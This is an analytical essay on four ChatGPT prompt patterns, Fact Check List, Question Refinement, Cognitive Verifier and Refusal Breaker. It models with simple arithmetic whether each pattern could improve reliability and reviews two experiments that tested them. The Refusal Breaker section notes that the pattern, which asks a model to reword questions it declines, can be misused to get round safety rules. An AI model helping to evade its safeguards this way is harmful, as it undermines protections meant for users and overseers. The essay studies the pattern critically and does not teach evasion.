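# Prompt patterns such as Fact Check List, Question Refinement, Cognitive Verifier and Refusal Breaker, and their effect on the reliability of answers

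## What the four patterns tell a model to do

A prompt is the text a person types to get a reply from a large language model such as ChatGPT. A prompt pattern is a named, reusable set of instructions for a prompt, meant to solve a recurring problem. Four patterns from a 2023 catalogue are relevant to whether a reader can trust the reply. With Fact Check List, the user asks the model to list the facts its answer depends on. With Question Refinement, the user asks it to suggest a better version of the question. With Cognitive Verifier, the user asks it to pose additional questions and combine the answers to them. With Refusal Breaker, the user asks it to explain why it can't answer a question and to offer rewordings that it could answer.

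Reliability covers how often the model's answers are right, whether a reader can spot the errors in them, and whether the model declines to answer when it does not know, which researchers call abstention. A prompt pattern can improve one of these without improving the others. For example, a list of checkable facts under a wrong answer may help the reader catch the mistake, but it does not correct the answer. A more precise question may raise the share of right answers without helping readers spot the errors that remain.

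A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps for GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model's layers then weigh the tokens against one another according to context, and the model uses the result to pick the next token, partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved, and another, top-k sampling, restricts the choice to the k most probable tokens. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce a good answer on one try and a poor one on the next, so a single good answer is weak evidence that the prompt works. Unless the product adds a search tool, the model doesn't look anything up, so asking for a list of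 facts only changes the text that the model continues.

### A form borrowed from software design

*A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (White, Fu and colleagues, 2023) came out in February of that year, about three months after ChatGPT. It described sixteen patterns, mostly for software developers. All nine authors worked in computer science at Vanderbilt University, and they took the format of their entries from that field.

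A software design pattern is a written solution to a problem that programmers keep meeting, such as how to let one part of a program react to changes in another without tying the two together. An entry usually has a name, an intent (what the pattern achieves), a motivation (why the problem matters), a structure, example code, and the consequences of using it, good and bad. White and colleagues kept nearly all of this, replacing the example code with an example prompt. The structure was harder to adapt, because programmers normally draw it in UML, a notation for diagramming the parts of a program, and a prompt consists of ideas. They also considered a formal grammar for prompts but rejected it because many users are not programmers, and people can phrase one idea in too many ways for a grammar to cover. They settled on "fundamental contextual statements", short sentences stating the ideas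 a prompt has to get across. Users can put those ideas in whatever words they like.

That choice makes the patterns easy to adapt but hard to test, because two people can follow the same entry correctly, write different prompts and get different results.

All four patterns also set rules for the rest of a conversation. A companion paper, *ChatGPT Prompt Patterns for Improving Code Quality* (White, Hays and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes such prompts, which typically open with a phrase like "from now on", from prompts that ask for something once. The user types one of the four patterns at the start and then asks questions as usual. This works because the model receives earlier parts of the conversation as input with each new message, and it can stop working for the same reason. In their entry on another pattern, White and colleagues warn that a model may lose track of its original instructions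 as the conversation grows. They do not repeat the warning for these four patterns, but it applies equally to them.

### One login question, four patterns

Suppose a developer is building a web application with FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, and asks ChatGPT, "How do I handle user authentication in my web application?" Given this plain prompt, with no pattern added, ChatGPT answers straight away, and the answer may well be general because the question mentions neither Python nor FastAPI. White and colleagues use this question only for Question Refinement, so the replies below for the other patterns are illustrations based on the wording of each pattern's entry.

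**Question Refinement.** The contextual statement is "Within scope X, suggest a better version of the question to use instead", and an optional second one has the model ask whether the user wants to switch to the new version. The scope keeps the model from rewording every question it gets. In the sample wording, the scope is software security, so before any answer the developer sees a longer question about how to handle authentication securely in FastAPI. The new question names three risks: cross-site scripting (an attacker gets code to run in another user's browser), cross-site request forgery (a hostile page makes the browser send requests the user never intended) and session hijacking (an attacker takes over someone's logged-in session). The developer accepts or declines the new question, and then the model answers.

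White and colleagues think the added detail is "likely" to lead to a better answer, but they warn that the pattern tends to narrow the inquiry quickly, so the user may miss "bigger picture" information. In their example, the refined question mentions neither password storage nor password guessing, and a developer who accepts it may never consider using an outside identity service instead of building a login. They suggest telling the model not to scope questions to particular languages or frameworks, but that gives up much of what made the refined question better. The model may also introduce terms the user does not know, or put a factual error into the question itself. The factual error seems the most awkward of these risks, since a user who has just accepted a question has little reason to doubt its assumptions.

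**Cognitive Verifier.** The user tells the model to generate "a number of additional questions that would help more accurately answer the question" and then to combine "the answers to the individual questions" into a final answer. The sample wording sets the number at three. Our developer might get questions about whether people will log in from a browser or a phone app, whether the application will store passwords itself, and whether an administrator must be able to log someone out at once. The developer replies to all three, and ChatGPT writes a final answer based on the replies.

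Fixing the number of questions keeps the burden on the user small. But White and colleagues point out that any limit may exclude an "invaluable" next question. In the login case, that question could be whether the application holds medical records. Without a limit, the model may produce so many questions that the user gives up.

A deeper problem, which the entry does not mention, is that it justifies the pattern partly with research on a different procedure. It cites work on least-to-most prompting as evidence that models often reason better when someone splits a question into smaller ones. In least-to-most prompting, the model solves its own sub-questions one after another. In the entry's sample wording, the person answers them: "When I have answered the three questions, combine the answers". A developer who replies "phone app only" supplies information the model could not have known, while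 a model that answers its own questions works only with what it already had. Evidence that either procedure helps is therefore not evidence that the other does.

Later versions of the pattern have not cleared this up. When White, Fu and colleagues revised *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* for a conference on software patterns, they renamed the pattern Question Decomposition and wrote that "the user and/or the LLM" should split up the main question. The sample wording stayed the same, and the user still answers. Vanderbilt University's teaching page *Prompt Patterns* keeps the old name and relies more on the user's answers. In its examples, the model asks which ingredients are in the kitchen or how large the travel budget is.

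**Fact Check List.** This pattern has three contextual statements. The model should "Generate a set of facts that are contained in the output", put them at a specific point, and choose the fundamental ones, meaning those that "could undermine the veracity of the output" if they were wrong. The sample wording puts the list at the end and limits it to cybersecurity. The developer would get the usual answer, followed by a few facts such as these: a browser does not let JavaScript read a cookie marked HttpOnly; bcrypt, a common method of scrambling passwords for storage, uses only the first 72 bytes of a password; a signed login token stays valid until it expires, unless the server keeps track of cancelled tokens. The list doesn't show whether the facts are correct, so the developer has to look them up.

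White and colleagues prefer to put the list after the answer because a reader who has read the answer will understand the items better and may already have noticed other facts that need checking. They concede that the list may itself contain errors. They report that the pattern worked for a requirements file, which names the libraries a Python program needs and their version numbers. ChatGPT often got those numbers wrong. But for a code sample, ChatGPT refused to make a list and replied that it could not check such a thing, "even though the code may have errors". An answer about logins in FastAPI would normally contain code, so the list could include the fact about HttpOnly cookies even if the code above it did not mark the cookie as HttpOnly.

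The advice about who should use the pattern is somewhat inconsistent. White and colleagues recommend it "whenever users are not experts in the domain" and say an expert can do without it. Yet they rely on users to judge whether the list is complete and accurate, because users "often have sufficient knowledge and context" to do so. This is partly reasonable, since anyone can check whether the listed items appear in the text above. But knowing which missing item would have undermined the answer takes expertise that these users are assumed to lack.

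Reflection, the other pattern in the catalogue's "Error Identification" category, is easy to confuse with Fact Check List. The user asks the model to "Explain the reasoning and assumptions behind your answer", optionally "so that I can improve my question". The developer might read, for example, why ChatGPT recommended tokens over server-side sessions, and that it had assumed a single server. In their overview, White and colleagues say the pattern requires the model to look over its own output and identify errors, but the contextual statements contain only a request for an explanation. A newcomer may not be able to follow the explanation, and it may contain mistakes that the reader cannot spot.

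The **Refusal Breaker** pattern applies only when the model cannot answer a question. The model should then "Explain why you can't answer the question" and "Provide one or more alternative wordings of the question that you could answer". The pattern does nothing for the login question, because ChatGPT can answer it. If the developer asked whether the company's login code is secure but pasted in no code, ChatGPT would reply that it has no code to examine, and might suggest asking about the most common mistakes in FastAPI login code. In White and colleagues' own example, someone asks for the meaning of life, and ChatGPT replies that it has no personal beliefs and suggests asking about philosophical perspectives on the matter.

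The Refusal Breaker entry gives two reasons why a model might refuse: it lacks the knowledge, or it cannot make sense of the phrasing. It separately warns that people can misuse the pattern to get round safety rules. The user may not overcome the refusal, the new questions may be of no interest, and the model may still not answer anything equivalent to the original. The developer in the example wanted to know about a particular piece of code, which a list of common mistakes does not address. The sample prompt asks for rewordings "of the question that you can't answer" and mistakenly omits the requirement that the model be able to answer the new version, which could matter to anyone who copies it.

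White and colleagues recommend another pattern for several of these weaknesses. They suggest adding Fact Check List and Reflection if Question Refinement puts errors into a question, and Fact Check List if Reflection gives a faulty explanation. If Fact Check List is faulty, the user has to notice. All these remedies ultimately depend on a person who reads carefully and knows enough, or who looks things up.

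### What the catalogue offers as evidence

White and colleagues drew their examples from prompts that people had posted online and from their own work with ChatGPT, and they tried all the prompts in the paid version. They write that the patterns "have been applied successfully to improve the outputs" of conversations. They also say they give examples "with and without the prompt", but none of these four patterns has an example that compares the two outputs. Question Refinement comes with an original question and a refined one, but no answer to either. Refusal Breaker comes with the single reply about the meaning of life. The entries for Cognitive Verifier and Fact Check List give sample wordings but no output.

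To measure a pattern's effect, someone would put questions with known answers to the model several times each, with the pattern and with a plain prompt, and count the right answers. For Fact Check List, they would also need to count how many real errors appeared on the list and, preferably, how many of those the users then caught. White and colleagues did none of this and did not claim to. A catalogue of software patterns traditionally records what practitioners have found useful, and by that standard theirs is careful about drawbacks. They call their documentation "useful, but insufficient", and expect some patterns to become unnecessary as models change.

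In the companion paper, published a month later, White and colleagues leave quantitative comparison to future research, as more patterns appear. They invite readers to try the prompts in their own fields. They also write that ChatGPT's tendency to produce wrong output confidently "requires close scrutiny from human users at this point".

### How the claim grew

Later texts dropped much of this caution. The group took the catalogue to the 30th Conference on Pattern Languages of Programs in October 2023, and the revised version carries a 2024 copyright. In its abstract, White and colleagues call the patterns "validated through successful application". The earlier wording was "applied successfully", and the revision contains no measurement that would account for the change. It covers thirteen patterns and no longer includes Question Refinement or Reflection. A trace of Reflection survives in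 the introduction to Fact Check List, which now says that the pattern, once it has produced the list, instructs the model to "introspect on its output to identify errors it can correct". The three contextual statements are essentially unchanged, and none of them tells the model to correct anything, so a reader who copies the prompt will get a list without the self-correction described in the introduction.

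In the 2025 revision of their survey, Chen and colleagues go further, writing that patterns such as Fact Check List "ensure the accuracy of generated content by highlighting ...". Highlighting a fact cannot ensure that it is accurate; at most it makes an error more likely to be found. They also state that "Research supports the effectiveness of prompt pattern catalogs", but the first work they cite for this is the catalogue itself, so a reader who follows the reference to learn whether Fact Check List works arrives back at the original proposal. They credit the companion paper with "demonstrating significant improvements in code quality", among other things, although it contains patterns and sample prompts and no measurements of improvement. The other two works they cite concern prompting practice in companies and the merging of several prompts into one.

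Vanderbilt University tells visitors to its teaching page that they can "drastically improve the quality of your outputs by writing effective prompts". The promise is about effective prompts in general, but it introduces a page of patterns, and most visitors will take it as a promise about those. The descriptions of the patterns come from White's online course. The entry for Fact Check List gives the three statements and one example, but omits the warnings that the list may be wrong and that ChatGPT refused to make one for code. The entry for Question Refinement omits the pattern's scope and the caveat about narrowing. The page leaves out Refusal Breaker and Reflection.

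*Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), a study of academic search, describes an automatic fact-checker and cites the catalogue, along with a survey, for the patterns in its prompt. It names four, and Fact Check List is not one of them. Two of the four, "epistemic calibration" and an "anti-hallucination constraint", are not among the catalogue's sixteen patterns. A third, Output Automater, means a request for an executable script in the catalogue but a strict data format in the study. The fact-checker gives the model excerpts from documents and tells it to judge each claim "using ONLY the provided EVIDENCE snippets". These excerpts are outside evidence, meaning information the model did not produce itself, and the wording of Fact Check List supplies none.

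## When each pattern could improve an answer, worked out in theory

A prompt pattern can give the model information it didn't have, get it to do more work with what it has, or leave the answer unchanged and help only the reader. We can sort the four patterns this way without an experiment, then use simple arithmetic to find how well each would have to work to be worth using.

### Where new information enters

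In the login example, no amount of skill at writing code could tell the model that people will log in only from a phone app. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, turns this kind of gap into a formal limit, the reliability ceiling of a task:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Here X is the prompt and Y is the answer the user wants. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone has read the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. A sum in arithmetic has a ceiling of 1, because the prompt settles the answer. The ceiling drops when two people could type the same words and need different answers, and a larger model can't get past it, because it still sees only the prompt. (The ceiling is a share of uncertainty, so a value of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of answers are right.)

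Majumdar divides the shortfall into missing information that someone could supply, such as the codebase, and matters of taste that have no settled answer. A clarifying reply from the user, a document search or a tool can supply the missing information, which raises the ceiling if it is relevant to the answer.

But models also make mistakes when the prompt contains everything needed to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), had no extra information about the word, but it took more steps, spelling the word out letter by letter, and got the correct answer of 1.

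In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give a general explanation of why extra steps can help. In classical information theory, processing data never adds information to it, but that theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For an observer with limited power, computation can make information usable that was present but out of reach, as when mathematicians derive new results from axioms they already had. The paper's theory is about what models learn from training data, so it supports extra steps in a prompt only by analogy.

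Of the four patterns, Cognitive Verifier has the best claim to adding new information, since the user's answers to the model's questions can make a better final answer possible. They help only if the user knows the answers. If a developer guesses whether an administrator must be able to log people out immediately, the model receives that guess as if it were a fact. If the model answers its own questions, the pattern adds computation but no new information, and a mistake in any of those answers can carry over into the final one. If three sub-answers were each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

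Question Refinement adds very little information, because the model builds the new question from the conversation and its training, and the user only accepts or rejects it. It may still help by bringing a detail from earlier in the conversation into the question, where the model will use it. Refusal Breaker doesn't give the model new information either, but its explanation may show the user what is missing. If the developer then pastes in the login code, the model has something new to work with. With Fact Check List, new information enters only when the reader looks something up, and the model doesn't have it unless the reader shares it.

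### Why a list at the end leaves the answer alone

Most language models write from left to right. Majumdar writes the probability of a whole reply as a product:

Q(y₁, …, y_L | X) = Q(y₁ | X) × Q(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × Q(y_L | y₁, …, y_(L−1), X)

Q is the probability the model assigns, y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the reply in order, and X is again the prompt. Each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model writes the fact list after the answer, so the list cannot affect the answer. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) makes the same point about explanations that follow an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested this and found that performance with reasoning placed after the answer was about the same as with no reasoning.

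The request for a list could still affect the answer, because the model reads it before it starts to answer. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) had three open models state their final answer immediately and then add a justification, a statement of confidence or a summary. Although the answer always came first, the models did best when the prompt asked for a justification and worst when it asked for a summary. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), models gave an explanation in a chosen language along with the passages that supported it. They picked largely the same passages whether the explanation or the passages came first, which suggests that an instruction affects the whole reply, not just the part it mentions. So asking for a fact list could shift the answer a little, perhaps towards claims that are easy to list. Neither experiment used a fact list, and the shift could make the answer better or worse.

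The list can affect later answers because it becomes part of the model's input. A developer who replies that the second item is wrong can get a better answer, but a false item that nobody notices can mislead the model from then on. The list can also affect an answer if the user tells the model to rewrite it in light of the items. A reasoning model may draft the list in its working before it writes the answer, so the list can affect the first answer too.

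That last route is less dependable than it sounds, because text that comes before an answer need not influence it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests this by cutting off the written reasoning after each sentence and asking the model for its answer at that point. If the answer has stopped changing, the remaining sentences probably didn't affect it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, or planted a mistake that implied the opposite answer, and concluded that models had often settled on the answer beforehand. A drafted list may likewise have no effect on the answer.

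Users could also ask for the list first, since the pattern only requires it to appear at "a specific point in the output". The items could then shape the answer, but any false items could shape it too, and the reader would lose the advantage that led White and colleagues to put the list last.

Diffusion language models are an exception to the whole argument because they don't have to settle their tokens from left to right. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) found that ordinary models lost a good deal of accuracy when told to answer first, while diffusion models mostly kept theirs because they tend to settle uncertain tokens, such as the final answer, late. With such a model, a list at the bottom could in principle shape the answer above it.

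### Fact lists: how many errors get past the reader

The numbers in this model and the three after it are illustrations that keep the arithmetic easy, except where a named study supplies them.

Suppose an answer contains w wrong claims. The fact list includes a share c of them, the reader checks a share v of the listed items, and on checking a wrong item the reader recognises the error with probability d. The reader then catches w × c × v × d errors, which leaves

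errors left = w(1 − cvd)

With w = 2, c = 0.6, v = 0.3 and d = 0.8, the product cvd is 0.144, so about 1.7 of the 2 errors remain.

Because the shares multiply, one low share limits the benefit of raising the others. If the reader checked every item, 1.04 errors would remain, compared with 1.52 if the model listed every error but the reader still checked only three items in ten. If the reader checked every item and recognised every listed error, 0.8 errors would still remain, because the list omits 40% of the wrong claims.

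These are errors in what the reader ends up believing; the text still contains both. Catching even one can help a lot, because it may lead the reader to distrust the whole answer. With these numbers, the reader has about a 27% chance of catching at least one of the two, if catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the other.

The formula overstates the pattern's benefit in one way, because it ignores the errors readers would have noticed without the list. Someone who would have caught 20% of the errors by reading carefully, but who now checks only the list, catches 14.4%.

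### Self-checks: when a second look pays

Now add a revision step, in which the model looks over its own answer and may replace it. Let a be the share of answers that were right to begin with, h the share of right answers that the revision spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

If a self-check spoils h = 2% of right answers and repairs r = 10% of wrong ones, a model that starts at 60% accuracy keeps 58.8 points and gains 4, ending at 62.8%. A model that starts at 90% keeps 88.2 points and gains 1, ending at 89.2%. The same self-check lowers the stronger model's accuracy because that model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair.

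Revision pays when it repairs more answers than it spoils, that is, when (1 − a)r > ah. Rearranged, the condition is

r / h > a / (1 − a), or equivalently a < r / (r + h)

With these rates, the break-even point is a starting accuracy of 83.3%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition and shows how quickly it tightens as starting accuracy rises. For revision to help, the repair rate has to be more than 3 times the spoiling rate at a starting accuracy of 75%, and more than 19 times at 95%. If revision spoils more than one right answer in 19 at 95%, accuracy falls even if every wrong answer is repaired.

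This treats a spoiled answer and a repaired one as equally important. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, includes a factor λ for how much worse it is to spoil an answer than to leave one unrepaired. Ignoring the extra computing, the condition becomes (1 − a)r > λah. With λ = 2, the break-even point falls from 83.3% to 71.4%. Real rates can be far from the ones used here. In six cases that Zhang details, h ranged from 1.4% to 19.1% and r from 20.7% to 48.1%.

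Repeating the self-check doesn't overcome the limit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if h and r stay constant, accuracy moves towards the break-even point, r / (r + h), wherever it started. After five rounds, the model that began at 60% reaches 71.0% and the one that began at 90% falls to 86.9%, as both approach 83.3%. Assuming constant rates overstates the weaker model's gains, since the errors that survive one round are probably the harder ones. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that passes after the first added almost no information.

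The repair rate may also fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits a repair into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. In its tests, the weaker models repaired errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the stronger one, and it proposes that this is because stronger models make "deeper" mistakes. If so, the 90% model would have a lower r than the 60% model and lose more than the example suggests.

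The usual reason to expect a model to catch its own mistakes is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Graph colouring, for example, means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can be hard, but checking one takes a single pass through the connections. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that this helps a language model, which may be retrieving something similar from its training when it appears to check. They found that GPT-4 often rejected its own valid solutions, which corresponds to a high h in the model used here. The argument applies better to a reasoning model that carries out the check step by step, as R1 did with the letters, than to GPT-4.

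If an outside program tests each colouring and lets the model revise only the failures, h is zero and the new accuracy is a + (1 − a)r, which can never be lower than a. The 60% model rises to 64% and the 90% model to 91%. But a model told that its answer is wrong may still not know the right one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* gave five models only a right-or-wrong signal about their first answers, and their accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided self-reflection. On the paper's four-choice questions, guessing among the three remaining options would have corrected a third of a model's errors.

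A reader who looks up an item on the fact list and reports back does a similar job, though less reliably than a program. The next answer can then draw on outside evidence, which Fact Check List can't provide by itself.

### Refined questions: a better answer to the wrong question

Suppose the model answers the user's original question correctly with probability p, and a refined version with probability s. Let m be the share of refined questions that keep the user's meaning. If a correct answer to some other question is worth nothing to the user, then

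accuracy after refinement = m × s

With p = 70%, s = 85% and m = 80%, the result is 68%, so the user ends up slightly worse off even though the refined questions are easier to answer well. To break even, m has to reach p / s, or about 82.4%.

Kalai and colleagues give an example in which a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model replies about cellphones. The model could make that mistake with a plain prompt too, so for a fair comparison these cases must also count as wrong in p. Refinement adds the risk of writing the wrong reading into the question itself, so that everything after it repeats the mistake. Anyone who then marks the answers against the refined questions will record 85% and report a large improvement, although only 68% of the answers are correct for what users wanted to know.

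Treating an answer to a related question as worth nothing is harsh, because it is sometimes what the user needed. If that were so in just one in ten of the cases where the meaning shifted, refinement would draw level at 70%.

In this calculation, the optional confirmation step turns a small loss into a gain, at least for users who know enough to see that the question has changed. Let u be the share of bad rewrites that the user spots and declines, and suppose the model then answers the original question with its usual accuracy p. Overall accuracy becomes ms + (1 − m)up. If users catch half of the bad rewrites, accuracy is 75%, and catching one in seven is enough to break even.

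### Refusals: what a wrong answer costs

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions with 90% accuracy and declines the other 20. It gets 72 right and 8 wrong. If a prompt then makes it answer the remaining 20, and it gets 30% of those right, the totals become 78 right and 22 wrong.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose each right answer earns 1 point, each refusal earns 0, and each wrong answer loses k points. Forcing the answers changes the score from 72 − 8k to 78 − 22k, which is an improvement only if 14k < 6, or k is below about 0.43. If wrong answers carry no penalty (k = 0), forcing scores higher, 78 to 72. If a wrong answer cancels out a right one (k = 1), declining scores higher, 64 to 56. At k = 9, which might suit a question about security, declining scores 0 and forcing scores −120.

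The general rule is to answer when the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k). Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a mistake, so that a model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above t. Most tests deduct nothing for mistakes; nine of the ten popular benchmarks they list mark answers only as right or wrong. On such a test a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", so a pattern that turned refusals into guesses would appear to improve the answers.

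Even measures designed with refusals in mind can disagree. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, list several in common use, and applied to the example they split:

| Measure | 20 declined | All answered |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of all questions | 72% | 78% |
| Right answers, out of questions answered | 90% | 78% |
| F-score (harmonic mean of the two above) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
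| Share right, minus 0.2 × share answered | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Pan and colleagues also describe a way to find out how a model would have answered the questions it declined. They let it decline on a first pass, then ask it those questions again with an instruction to answer everything. If 90% of the second-pass answers were right instead of 30%, most of the refusals in the example would have been needless, and forcing the answers would be worthwhile for any k below 9.

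Refusal Breaker rewords a question rather than forcing an answer, so its effect depends on why the model declined. If a new wording leads the user to supply the missing code, accuracy on those 20 questions could rise well above 30%. If the model instead substitutes questions that are easier for it to answer, the same problem arises as with refined questions. The model might answer 90% of the new questions correctly, but if only a third of them still ask what the user wanted to know, the user would again get a correct answer to the intended question only 30% of the time.

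The penalty k also depends on the reader, because a wrong answer does less damage if someone catches it before it ends up in the code. A fact list could therefore make it a little safer to let a model guess. With the shares used earlier, though, the reader catches about one error in seven, so k would fall by at most about a seventh, before counting the time spent checking.

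## Controlled tests of the named patterns

Two experiments tested Cognitive Verifier by name, and one of them also tested Question Refinement. Neither tested Fact Check List or Refusal Breaker, so evidence on those two has to come from experiments on similar instructions under other names. Both experiments compared patterns with one another, not with a plain prompt.

### Sorting and tracing requirements

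In *Requirements Engineering using Generative AI* (2023, republished as a book chapter in 2024), Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues tested five patterns from the catalogue on GPT-3.5 turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The first task was to sort software requirements into functional ones, which state what a program must do ("the system shall email a receipt"), and non-functional ones, which state how well it must do it ("pages shall load within two seconds"). The second was to trace which requirements depend on each other. For each task, they wrote one prompt per pattern: Question Refinement, Cognitive Verifier, Persona (the model plays an expert), Template (the model fills in a fixed format) and Context Manager (the user tells the model what to take into account and what to ignore).

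The sorting task used PROMISE, a public set of 621 requirements, 253 of them functional and 368 non-functional. A program drew 50 at random, sent them to the model with one of the prompts, and compared the model's labels with the correct ones. It repeated this with a new draw until each prompt had five runs. The tracing task used the specifications of a home temperature-control system and a game, with the cross-references deleted. The model had to list every requirement connected to one picked at random, again five times per prompt. Both tasks were run with the model's temperature set to 0, 0.4 and 1.

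Ronanki and colleagues relied mainly on precision, recall and the F-score. In the sorting task, precision is the share of requirements labelled non-functional that are non-functional. Recall is the share of all non-functional requirements that the model found, and the F-score combines the two. The researchers gave less weight to accuracy because most requirements in a specification are unrelated to any given one, so a model can miss related requirements in the tracing task and still score high on accuracy.

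Ronanki and colleagues ranked Question Refinement first in both tasks and Cognitive Verifier second, followed by Persona, Template and Context Manager. In tracing, Question Refinement had the highest average precision, F-score and accuracy. In sorting, it again had the highest average precision, but Cognitive Verifier did slightly better on recall, F-score and accuracy. They seem to have put Question Refinement ahead in sorting because its scores changed less with temperature. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across the three temperature settings, compared with 1.7 for Cognitive Verifier.

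Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Five draws of 50 give 250 labels, so if a prompt gets 75% of them right, random sampling alone gives its score a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 250), or 2.7 percentage points. If the program made new draws at each temperature, accuracy would vary by about that much even if temperature had no effect. The standard deviations for the five patterns were 0.8, 1.7, 2.0, 3.3 and 4.8, and their average is close to the 2.7 points expected from sampling alone. By the same calculation, two equally good prompts would differ by more than 3.9 points about a third of the time at any one temperature. Ronanki and colleagues call the effect of temperature on Question Refinement "statistically insignificant", but they report no significance test.

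### No plain prompt, and nobody to reply

Ronanki and colleagues did not test a plain prompt, though one would have been easy to add. In the sorting task, the prompts for Question Refinement, Cognitive Verifier and Context Manager all start with the same instruction to classify the list, then add a sentence or two for the pattern. Sending that instruction alone would have shown whether the additions helped. Without this baseline, it is unclear how many of the five patterns, if any, would have beaten a plain prompt. Some of the measures are also easy to score well on. A model that labelled every requirement non-functional would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 59% and an F-score of 74%.

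The lack of a user is a bigger problem for the top two patterns, Question Refinement and Cognitive Verifier. The Question Refinement prompt tells the model to suggest a better question "if needed" and to ask whether the user would like to use it. The Cognitive Verifier prompt says "Ask me questions if needed to break the given task into smaller subtasks". Both can lead the model to ask the user something, but a program ran the experiment, and Ronanki and colleagues don't describe any step in which someone accepted a suggested question or answered one from the model. They also don't report how often the model asked anything.

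If the model had stopped to ask a question, its reply would probably have contained no labels to score. Both patterns scored well, so the model presumably gave labels without asking most of the time, as "if needed" allowed it to. In that case, the result did not depend on any refined question or user's answer. The experiment measured how an extra sentence affects GPT-3.5 turbo's labels and did not test the patterns themselves.

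Question Refinement also had little to improve in this task, because the prompt already contained the requirements and the two labels. Asking how to label borderline requirements could have helped, but only if the model received an answer. Alhoshan, Ferrari and Zhao (2025), in *How Effective are Generative Large Language Models in Performing Requirements Classification?*, note that students did most of the original labelling of PROMISE, and that other researchers later relabelled it because a single requirement can be both functional and about quality.

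The prompt used to test Context Manager also did not match the pattern's description. *Prompt Engineering Guidelines for Using Large Language Models in Requirements Engineering* (Ronanki, Arvidsson and Axell, 2025) describes the pattern as the catalogue does, as a way for users to specify or remove context. The prompt instead told the model to "explain the reasoning and assumptions behind your response" and to address any ambiguities or limitations. This is almost word for word the catalogue's Reflection pattern, so the last place in the ranking probably applies to Reflection.

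In tracing, this prompt had the lowest precision, recall and F-score of the five. In sorting, recall dropped from 73% at the lowest temperature to 49% at the highest, while precision rose by 6 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a 24-point fall. The model may have sorted worse because it also had to explain its decisions. Or the program that read the replies may have failed to find some of the labels, because a reply that explains 50 decisions is long. If the program counted missing labels as misses, one or two unreadable replies out of five would be enough to cause the fall without lowering precision. Ronanki and colleagues don't say how many replies the program failed to read.

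### Programmers working with ChatGPT

In *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT*, Hyun, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 36 people with at least two years' experience of Python one pattern each to use for 70 minutes of programming. Nine people used each pattern. Three of the patterns are in the catalogue: Cognitive Verifier, Reflection and Alternative Approaches, in which the model offers several ways to do a task. The fourth, Few-Shot, isn't in the catalogue and puts worked examples in the prompt. Participants could write code by hand only after ChatGPT had failed three times on the same problem. Hyun and colleagues balanced the groups by experience rather than assigning people purely at random.

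Twelve participants worked on five short programming problems, which were too easy to show differences between the patterns. Ten participants passed all 72 tests, and the other two passed 90% and 92%. The remaining 24 participants, six per pattern, had to build an online shop with five interdependent classes from a written specification. Anyone who passed 121 of its 128 tests could go on to a second project, a smart gym with 100 more tests. The score was the share of all 228 tests passed. The best participant passed about 121, so hardly anyone reached the second project.

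| Pattern | Average share of tests passed | Lowest to highest | Users' average rating of accuracy (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-Shot | 48% | 41% to 52% | 60 |
| Reflection | 33% | 11% to 53% | 62 |
| Alternative Approaches | 33% | 7% to 48% | 64 |
| Cognitive Verifier | 32% | 16% to 39% | 68 |

All six people who used Few-Shot scored higher than all six who used Cognitive Verifier. Hyun and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0005 for this difference from a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two groups by the order of their scores. That value can't be right, because the smallest two-sided p-value the exact test can give for two groups of six is 1 in 462, or about 0.002. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance. The three catalogue patterns, however, had almost the same average score, and the spread within each group was far larger than the gaps between the averages.

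The people who used Cognitive Verifier gave it the highest average rating for accuracy and were the most eager to use their pattern again, although their code passed the fewest tests. With six people per group, the 8-point difference in ratings could be chance, but the mismatch between ratings and test results is a reason not to rely on users' impressions as evidence that a pattern works.

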